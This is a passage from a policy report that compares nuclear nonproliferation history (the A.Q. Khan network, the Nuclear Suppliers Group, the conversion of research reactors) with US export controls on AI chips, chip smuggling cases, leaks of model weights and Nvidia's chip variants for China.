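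The State Department has also proposed spending up to $50 million on a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify cargo with cryptographic records, beginning in Panama. Qualifying shipments would get through customs faster. If the system worked, several governments could see the same information about sensitive shipments, a little like the exchange of notices among nuclear suppliers. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money.

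The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would leave allies much less choice. According to *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the American government would have 150 days to assess whether allied countries had adopted comparable limits on exporting and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries. Supporters in Congress have attached the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which makes it more likely to pass.

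The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reports the government's view that the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry. Members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The Netherlands already restricts exports to China and shares much of the American worry about them, so its objection is mainly to Washington deciding its policy.

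### Few manufacturers and one main rule-maker

On paper, chips should be much easier to control than nuclear goods because buyers have fewer alternative suppliers. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

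| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of each controlled item | 6 to 59 for dual-use goods | One to three at many steps |
| Who writes the rules | 48 governments, by consensus | Mainly the United States, with Dutch and Japanese rules on equipment |
| Main target | Any country without full safeguards, except the five nuclear powers and India | China and companies based there |
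| How a buyer can qualify | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material | Obtain a licence, on terms that Washington can change |
| After a refusal | Other members consult the government that refused | No common procedure for chips |

However, concentration complicates cooperation. With dozens of manufacturers in many countries, nuclear exporters had to agree on rules because no single government could stop a sale. The United States can block most sales of advanced chips by itself, so it has had less need to bargain, and its allies have had fewer chances to shape rules that they could defend at home as their own. Having few suppliers also makes each one matter more. A buyer can get only some pumps from one of 59 pump makers that ignores the rules, but American officials would have no alternative to ASML if the Netherlands stopped cooperating. They could only try to enforce American law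 on the Dutch company through the American parts in its machines.

The Suppliers Group's rules apply to any country that refuses full safeguards, and a government can end the restriction by accepting them, as South Africa did in 1991. No comparable step would entitle China to unlimited chips, because American officials worry about China's power as well as about what any particular data centre is doing. A country that cannot qualify has a strong reason to build substitutes, as India did with reactors and as China is doing with far more money and engineers than India had.

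China, unlike Iraq, can also retaliate, because it has a near-monopoly on rare earths, metals that the United States needs for chipmaking and many other industries. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. After Presidents Trump and Xi met that autumn, the United States suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. In return China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

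### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a general standard for chip controls, which lack one. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet international safeguards on AI development. A new International AI Agency would help write the safeguards and check compliance. A country that regulated its large training runs and kept track of its chips could buy as many as it liked, and a country that lost access could regain it by complying.

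Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases a proposal on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposal is closer to the Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, because it covers the buyer's whole country, whereas Article III requires safeguards only on what the exporter supplies and the material made with it. The broader scope matters for chips because an exporter that checked only its own shipment would learn nothing about a secret cluster of other chips in the same country.

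The plan would begin with a registry of numbered chips, then add records of each change of owner and random audits. Functions built into the chips would come later, and the link to the agency's safeguards would come last. Belfield argues that the plan would need few active participants, since the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most chip trade unaffected. Belfield, Sastry and other colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. And because new generations arrive so quickly, no buyer could evade the agreement for long by stockpiling chips.

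These governments might join because they fear dangerous models themselves, or because they would not want the developers they had just begun to regulate to move to a "compute haven", which Belfield compares to a tax haven. Once the agreement existed, other countries would join to keep their access to chips.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and rival supply chains. It might also seem to repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it, and so could China, which Belfield expects to be outside the new agency at first. Belfield replies that export controls already create most of these problems, and that the agreement would at least offer a way out of them.

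Events since 2024 have weakened that reply. Belfield argued then that the controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, so renewed access would be a strong reward for accepting safeguards. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to license some of those chips to Chinese buyers. Its conditions include independent testing, checks on customers and enough supply for Americans, but BIS does not ask how China regulates the training of AI models. As with the Indian exemption, a supplier with other interests gave the reward without obtaining the safeguards. Belfield also expected China to need years, perhaps decades, to build its own supply chain. Analysts now expect Chinese designers to take nearly all of their home market, though with much less total compute than American companies have.

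The idea still has an advantage over current policy, because Dutch ministers could defend a standard that applied to every country more easily than an American demand to match American rules. But it needs a safeguards agency that does not exist, and Belfield stresses that the case for the idea depends on large training runs continuing to produce the best models.

### What the controls might achieve

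Most published estimates concern the compute gap between the United States and China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, compares two policies and measures the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then narrows. In the strict scenario, the government enforces controls on chip rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. The result in 2030 depends on how well China expands its own chip production.

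| US–China compute gap in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030 the growth of Chinese chip production affects the size of the American lead about as much as American policy does. Strict controls with fast Chinese growth leave the same fivefold lead as a transactional policy with slow growth. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others have argued that tighter controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance. If controls made Chinese production grow fast, and sales would have kept it slow, the United States would end the decade with the same lead under either policy, though strict controls would still have given it a larger lead in 2027.

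Whether that earlier lead is worth having depends on how AI develops in the meantime. Rhodium Group describes one camp, including Anthropic and many supporters of tough controls, that thinks AI systems may soon build their own successors and give the leader a decisive advantage. For them, the gap in 2027 matters most. People who expect gradual progress have more reason to focus on the gap in 2030 and beyond.

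Allies partly determine how likely the fast case is. Epoch AI's lowest forecast for Huawei assumes it cannot buy foreign memory, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. Chinese factories also need spare parts and repairs for the Dutch and Japanese machines they already own, which is why the MATCH Act covers servicing. The strict scenario, with slow Chinese growth and a seventeenfold gap, is therefore hard to imagine without cooperation from the governments the bill would antagonise.

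Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Nuclear export rules similarly slowed India, which still built reactors but was short of fuel until the suppliers decided to sell to it.

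## The A.Q. Khan network and the leakage of chips, chip technology and models

Export rules stop only the sellers who obey them or get caught. From the mid-1970s until 2003, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan bought and then resold the technology for enriching uranium, often through companies in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Smugglers now move AI chips to China in much the same way. Knowledge of how to make chips also leaks through front companies and recruited engineers. The weights of trained models leak too, and anyone who obtains the file can copy them.

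### A purchasing network

In May 1972 Khan started work at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he was inside Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but no official clearance. He offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test. Later that year his employers had him translate documents on the newest German centrifuges, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

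The list of suppliers was as useful as the blueprints. Pakistan bought from companies that Khan already knew, many of them Dutch, and first enriched uranium in April 1978.

Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan since soon after he took the job. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because he had never received a proper summons. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

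In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence agencies did not notice that he had gone from buying to selling. Iran was the first major customer. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's chief lieutenant, later told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges, in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Iraq turned Khan down because it suspected a trap. North Korea seems to have received designs and a few sample machines, though the details are uncertain.

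Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. In *AQ Khan Redux?*, the British think tank RUSI puts this at around a million parts. Khan's network reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya, which also received the design of a Chinese warhead. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) estimated that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network.

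### The factory in Malaysia

Roughly half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East made the parts for Libya. The best known was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of how SCOPE came to make centrifuge parts.

Tahir offered SCOPE a one-off order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million), supposedly for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to run the work. Tinner took back the drawings after each part was finished and deleted the computer files, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The metal came from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore and was not on any control list. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to centrifuges.

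The police had an obvious interest in clearing a Malaysian company, but Albright and Hinderstein also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the real buyer.

By then the CIA had a source inside the factory. Sanger and Bonner of The New York Times report that satellites followed five containers from Malaysia to Dubai, where someone relabelled them "used machinery" and moved them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship in the Italian port of Taranto and removed the containers. They missed centrifuge parts from Turkey, which stayed on board and went on to Libya.

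Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and showed the IAEA what it had bought. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. He said he had acted alone, which many experts doubted, and President Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards.

### Why the controls failed

Khan's middlemen spread the work so widely that most companies saw only a few parts and had no reason to suspect they were for a centrifuge. Workshops sent their products to Dubai with certificates naming a false end user, and traders there repackaged them for Libya. The network also bought goods just below the specifications that required a licence. Albright and Hinderstein add that membership of the Suppliers Group sometimes helped the smugglers. Turkey and South Africa were members, so companies there could buy from other members with almost no checks on where the goods went.

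Officials were slow to act even when they had evidence. Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme. In 1995, UN inspectors found a memo about Khan's offer to Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein blame successive Pakistani governments for denying everything, and the United States for repeatedly putting other priorities ahead of stopping Khan.

### Resolution 1540

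The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not list such parts, Malaysia had not joined the Additional Protocol, and its nuclear licensing act did not cover them. The UN Security Council tried to close such gaps in April 2004. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export of weapons-related goods, along with the related financing and transport. States must also check end users and punish violations. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on all 191 UN members at the time without a treaty.

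Some developing countries resented the Security Council imposing the duties in Resolution 1540, and many lacked the staff to carry them out. A committee with a mandate until November 2032 monitors how states apply the resolution, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. According to the United Nations record of a 2025 briefing, a political deadlock had held up the committee's programme of work and left expert posts vacant.

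In May 2004 the members of the Suppliers Group also agreed to adopt "catch-all" laws, which let officials stop an unlisted export if it might be meant for a nuclear weapon. Partly because of the Khan affair, Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010 to meet its duties under Resolution 1540, and included a catch-all clause. In July 2025 it used that clause to require permits for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips.

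### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that controlling supply matters less than governments believe. Kemp, the MIT specialist who later led the proposal to cap the enrichment of power-reactor fuel at 10–12%, studied the history of centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. A simple centrifuge still needs only 1960s technology, while ordinary engineering has since improved almost everywhere. Nearly any state could therefore build centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials, and a small secret plant would be very hard to detect.

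In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that 13 of the 20 states in Kemp's study built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives slightly different figures of 14 countries and 21 programmes. A contractor's report had warned American officials decades earlier that a small clandestine plant would not be too difficult to build, though a less developed country would need help to do it quickly (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*).

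Kemp concludes that governments should work mainly on the reasons states want bombs, such as fear of an enemy or the wish for status. He would still keep controls, because they make advanced centrifuges harder to build and can stop a badly organised programme. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

Albright and Hinderstein had written in 2005 that Iran was unlikely to have mastered centrifuges without Khan. Both views can be right, because Kemp's evidence shows that many states could master centrifuges, while theirs concerns how one state did so and how soon. Khan's sales saved his buyers years of work, and the 2015 deal with Iran later tried to secure a year of delay. Kemp's argument is strongest against anyone who expects controls to work forever.

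### Smuggled chips

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four American cases that prosecutors made public between November 2025 and October 2026. Much of what follows is still only alleged.

A company in Tampa, Florida, with a name like a property firm's, sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Hao Global, in Texas, dealt in $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some labelled "adapter modules". The owner of a Californian company allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers through third countries with false paperwork, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In the largest case, people linked to the server maker Supermicro allegedly sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which sent at least $510 million worth of them on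 to China.

The last case involved an unusually direct attempt to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to replace the real ones (Fortune, 2026). Before Commerce Department officials visited in December 2025, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Surveillance cameras filmed them. An inspector who only counted servers and checked serial numbers would not have noticed that the real ones were gone.

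| Method | Khan network | Chip smuggling cases |
|---|---|---|
| Front companies | Trading and computer firms in Dubai | A "property" firm in Tampa; a Texas company with almost no assets |
| False description | "Used machinery"; oil and gas parts | "Adapter modules" |
| Transit point | Dubai | Malaysia, Thailand |
| Deceiving officials | False end-user certificates | Forged buyers' papers; dummy servers |

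Employees of the manufacturers have also faced charges. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the central figure, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker for illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At eight chips per server, the servers held 1,040 chips, with the raw computing power of about 2,600 H100s.

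Dennis totals the four American cases at about $974 million. At around $31,000 for an H100, that would buy about 31,000 chips, or 0.16% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That many chips would hardly affect the balance between the United States and China, but in one cluster running at 40% of full speed, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months.

Far more chips are smuggled than appear in prosecutions, but nobody knows how many more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors also see only part of each scheme. The $510 million in the Supermicro case appears to cover three weeks of shipments in spring 2025.

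Smuggled chips are useful much sooner than Khan's goods were. Libya received crates of parts for a plant it never assembled, whereas a server works once someone connects it to power and a network. Chip smuggling may also be harder to break up. Khan's partners depended on a shared library of centrifuge designs and a few trusted middlemen, so exposing those damaged the whole business. A chip smuggler needs only money, a company and a shipping agent, and the four American cases seem to involve separate rings. Tracking the chips' location would help against every ring.

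### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether it was helping Chinese customers obtain controlled chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Rhodium Group describes how the Commerce Department put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing it to act.

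Hours after his return, on 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Anyone selling them American technology now needs a licence, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. In the rule, Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, thinks Megaspeed may still be able to get less powerful chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

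Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists have asked the department to investigate Nvidia as well, including whether the company kept selling to customers after it had evidence of diversion or "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

American officials also delayed acting against Khan, but they did so to collect intelligence and later to keep Pakistan as an ally. If the reports about Megaspeed are accurate, officials in that case held back after the seller intervened. The nuclear industry never had a supplier with as much influence in Washington as Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI boom.

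Megaspeed's chips may not have needed to enter China, since a Chinese company could rent them in Southeast Asia. A BIS rule issued during the scandal now restricts such rentals.

### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company for which it had made a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS blacklisted Sophgo and related companies in January 2025, citing a risk of diversion to Huawei.

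This scheme also used a false end user, but at the factory instead of the port, and it involved far more chips. CSIS reported in 2025 that government officials believed TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's 910C processor combines two, so they could make up to a million processors, each with about four-fifths of an H100's speed on paper. Even if a quarter failed during assembly, the rest would equal about 600,000 H100s, about 19 times as many as the $974 million in the American smuggling cases would buy. The foundry rules described earlier, which require TSMC to presume that an advanced processor is controlled, are aimed at this kind of deception.

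### Engineers and lithography

Khan took blueprints from a Dutch company, and another Dutch company, ASML, disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data about its technology. The skills of experienced staff are harder to protect than files, and hiring those staff is usually legal. Liang Mong-song, once a senior research manager at TSMC, became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, in 2017. In 2023 SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones without extreme ultraviolet machines.

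China is now trying to build those machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

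Kemp's argument transfers only partly to chipmaking. No country has built an advanced chip industry alone, and the leading technology keeps improving, unlike the simple centrifuge of the 1960s. If China copied ASML's current machine by 2030, it would still be behind what ASML sells by then. But a state with a fixed goal, such as training a model that can already be trained today, does not have to catch up with anyone. Kemp's argument fits that state better each year, because its factories and algorithms keep improving.

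### Copied weights

Libya could not use the warhead design it got from Khan's network without highly enriched uranium, which it could not yet make. Model weights have no such missing ingredient, because they are already the product of the developer's training compute, and whoever obtains them does not need to repeat the training.

DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer published its weights in January 2025, shows how much easier it is to copy a model than to train one. Training it takes about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about five months for a company with 760 H100s running at 40% of full speed. Its 671 billion parameters, stored mostly as 8-bit numbers, take up about 671 gigabytes, which can be copied in an hour and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing from an inventory.

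Running a copied model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it. A single server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold all of R1, and it has no more raw speed than eight H100s. Even the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, which allows clusters of up to 16 H100s without monitoring, would permit such a server. Chip controls can therefore limit large-scale use of a copied model, but they do little to limit who can have one.

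Developers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves their servers. At 10 megabits a second, copying R1 would take six days, which gives a security team time to notice. Sharing weights with selected outsiders is riskier. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without seeing its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These accounts served the same purpose as false end users in smuggling, but no goods crossed a border.

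### Who can still be kept out

In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even if they were in the United States. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that export controls have a poor record on software and data compared with physical goods.

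Export law has long restricted access to technology by nationality. The United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, and a similar rule would have covered Khan's translation work at Almelo. Such a rule suits an online model better than centrifuge drawings in one respect, because users never receive the weights and the developer can end their access at any time. But it also shuts out allies and foreign-born engineers at American companies, and people can get around it by borrowing an account.

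Export licensing also cannot restrict weights that are already public. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, choose to publish the weights of strong models, and they need no American export licence to do so. If Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is right, keeping closed American weights secret protects a lead of only a few months.

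## Converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel and selling weaker chips abroad

A supplier that does not want to refuse a customer can sell a less dangerous version of the product. The United States has done this with research-reactor fuel since 1978, and Nvidia has done it with AI chips for China since 2022. The fuel programme removed bomb material from dozens of countries and did little harm to research there. The weaker chips have mostly made computing more expensive for Chinese developers.

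### Bomb material in research reactors

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, not electricity. The United States began supplying them to other countries under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme of civilian nuclear exports. *Global Threat Reduction Initiative*, a brochure from Argonne National Laboratory, gives a figure of about 1,200 kg a year for US exports of HEU by the early 1970s. At 90% enrichment, that would be more than 40 significant quantities.

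Scientists wanted more intense neutron beams, so operators had to split more uranium-235 in a small core without replacing the fuel too often. They could pack more uranium into each fuel element or use more highly enriched uranium. Once the United States began exporting weapon-grade fuel in 1958, raising the enrichment was easier. Engineers stopped developing denser fuels, and operators adopted highly enriched uranium (HEU) even for reactors that would have run well without it. By about 1980, roughly four tonnes of Western-supplied HEU were circulating through research reactors, including some on university campuses.

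The Ford and Carter administrations asked scientists for a technical solution, and in 1978 the Department of Energy started a programme, led by Argonne, to replace the fuel. An international study that ended in 1980 set the conditions for the new fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reports that safety margins and fuel reliability could not fall below those of the HEU design, and that neutron flux (the intensity of the neutrons) per kilowatt could fall only marginally.

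### Packing in more uranium

The fuel in most of these reactors is a thin layer of uranium compound and aluminium powder, sealed between aluminium sheets. The amount of uranium-235 in each cubic centimetre is the density of the uranium multiplied by its enrichment. If the enrichment falls from 93% to 19.75%, the uranium has to be about 4.7 times as dense to keep that amount the same.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Currently-Qualified Fuels* lists the highest uranium densities in use in 1978 and the densities the programme later approved for low-enriched fuel. The table's uranium-235 columns are based on enrichments of 93% and 19.75%.

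| Fuel | HEU fuel in 1978: uranium (g/cm³) | Uranium-235 (g/cm³) | Approved LEU fuel: uranium (g/cm³) | Uranium-235 (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminide | 1.7 | 1.58 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Oxide | 1.3 | 1.21 | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| Uranium-zirconium hydride | 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Silicide | not in use | | 4.8 | 0.95 |

Silicide fuel can replace HEU fuel with a density of up to about 1 g/cm³, which was enough for many reactors. It can't match the densest aluminide fuel, because replacing that would require low-enriched uranium at 8 g/cm³.

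Denser fuels also have to survive radiation. Argonne and its partners tested a different silicide at about 6 g/cm³, but its crystal structure broke down under irradiation, and they judged it unsafe beyond the tested limits. The Department of Energy stopped developing new fuels in 1989 and did not restart until 1995. Most work since then has been on uranium-molybdenum alloys, which can hold far more uranium.

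The extra uranium-238 in low-enriched fuel absorbs neutrons, so a converted core needs somewhat more uranium-235 than before and usually gives a weaker beam for the same power. The loss in beam intensity is typically around 5–15%, though it varies with the reactor and the position of the experiment.

### Reactors that converted, closed or still use HEU

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the programme, counts 111 reactors converted or confirmed shut since 1978 (*111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan*, 2025). An earlier count, in the American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors*, had 71 conversions and 31 permanent closures. Nearly a third of the reactors counted as successes in that count had therefore closed, and some would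 have closed anyway.

The programme has slowed as it has reached reactors that are harder to convert. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, written around 2017, counted 95 sites and reported that NNSA hoped to convert another 61 by 2035, for a total of 156. NNSA has added about two a year since then, which would bring the total to about 130 by 2035.

American teams have also removed or confirmed the disposal of more than seven tonnes of HEU and plutonium around the world. That is tiny compared with the 1,100 tonnes of HEU in or available for weapons, but some of it was in lightly guarded places. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports that a team took the last 13.5 kg of uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 reactor in 2026. The reactor had been shut since the early 1990s, so the uranium had gone unused for more than 30 years.

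The reactors not yet converted are mostly those that need the most uranium-235 in the smallest space. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* says that many of them cannot meet their performance requirements with any approved low-enriched fuel. Five powerful American reactors are among them. Belgium's BR2 has got as far as submitting a safety assessment for its new fuel, according to gHale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (2026). According to GAO, the United States still supplies HEU to some research reactors at home and abroad.

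Germany's FRM II, near Munich, is the most contentious case because it opened in 2004, long after silicide fuel was available. Its designers relied on a statement in the 1980 study that allowed HEU for a few reactors. Nuclear Engineering International notes that the study expected low-enriched fuel to reach only about 3 g/cm³, but within five years engineers were testing full cores at 4.8 g/cm³. The United States opposed the design, and Russia supplied the HEU. FRM II's fuel holds uranium at up to 3 g/cm³ and about 93% enrichment, so an equivalent low-enriched fuel would need about 14 g/cm³, close to solid metal. World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (November 2026) reported that the French company Framatome had made the first test plates, using depleted uranium.

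Operators had reasons to cooperate. A 1992 American law allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only to reactors that had no suitable low-enriched fuel and had agreed to convert once it became available. The United States also took back spent fuel, which many operators had no way to dispose of.

### From the A800 to the H20

The first American chip rule, in October 2022, covered a data-centre chip only if it exceeded two limits, 4,800 TPP of processing power and 600 gigabytes a second of communication with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia slowed their links to 400 gigabytes a second, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

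BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and controlling chips on processing power alone. It also set lower limits based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies getting around the rule by combining many small chips. A chip needed a licence at 2,400 TPP if its density was at least 1.6, or at 1,600 TPP if its density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

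The table uses Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Main period of sale to China | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until 2022 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 2022–2023 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | Licence required from launch | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2024–2025 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
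| H200 | 2026, under licence | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory, because the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. That summer the Trump administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

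### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers. A BIS rule issued the following January allows case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the chip must also be on sale in the United States already, which rules out designs made only for export. The Center for a New American Security (2026) found that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X met both this rule and the terms of a related tariff.

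The government takes its share through a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips have to enter the country for independent testing, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the tariff presumably applies then. According to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, sales to China are also capped at 50% of American sales of the same product. The rules therefore limit quantity as well as quality, but the cap rises with American demand.

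ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists further conditions on buyers. Applicants must describe the security of the buyer's site, and model weights trained on the chips may not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Read literally, the second condition would stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s, though it is unclear how BIS would find out which chips the developer had used. BIS may also have rushed its reviews. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

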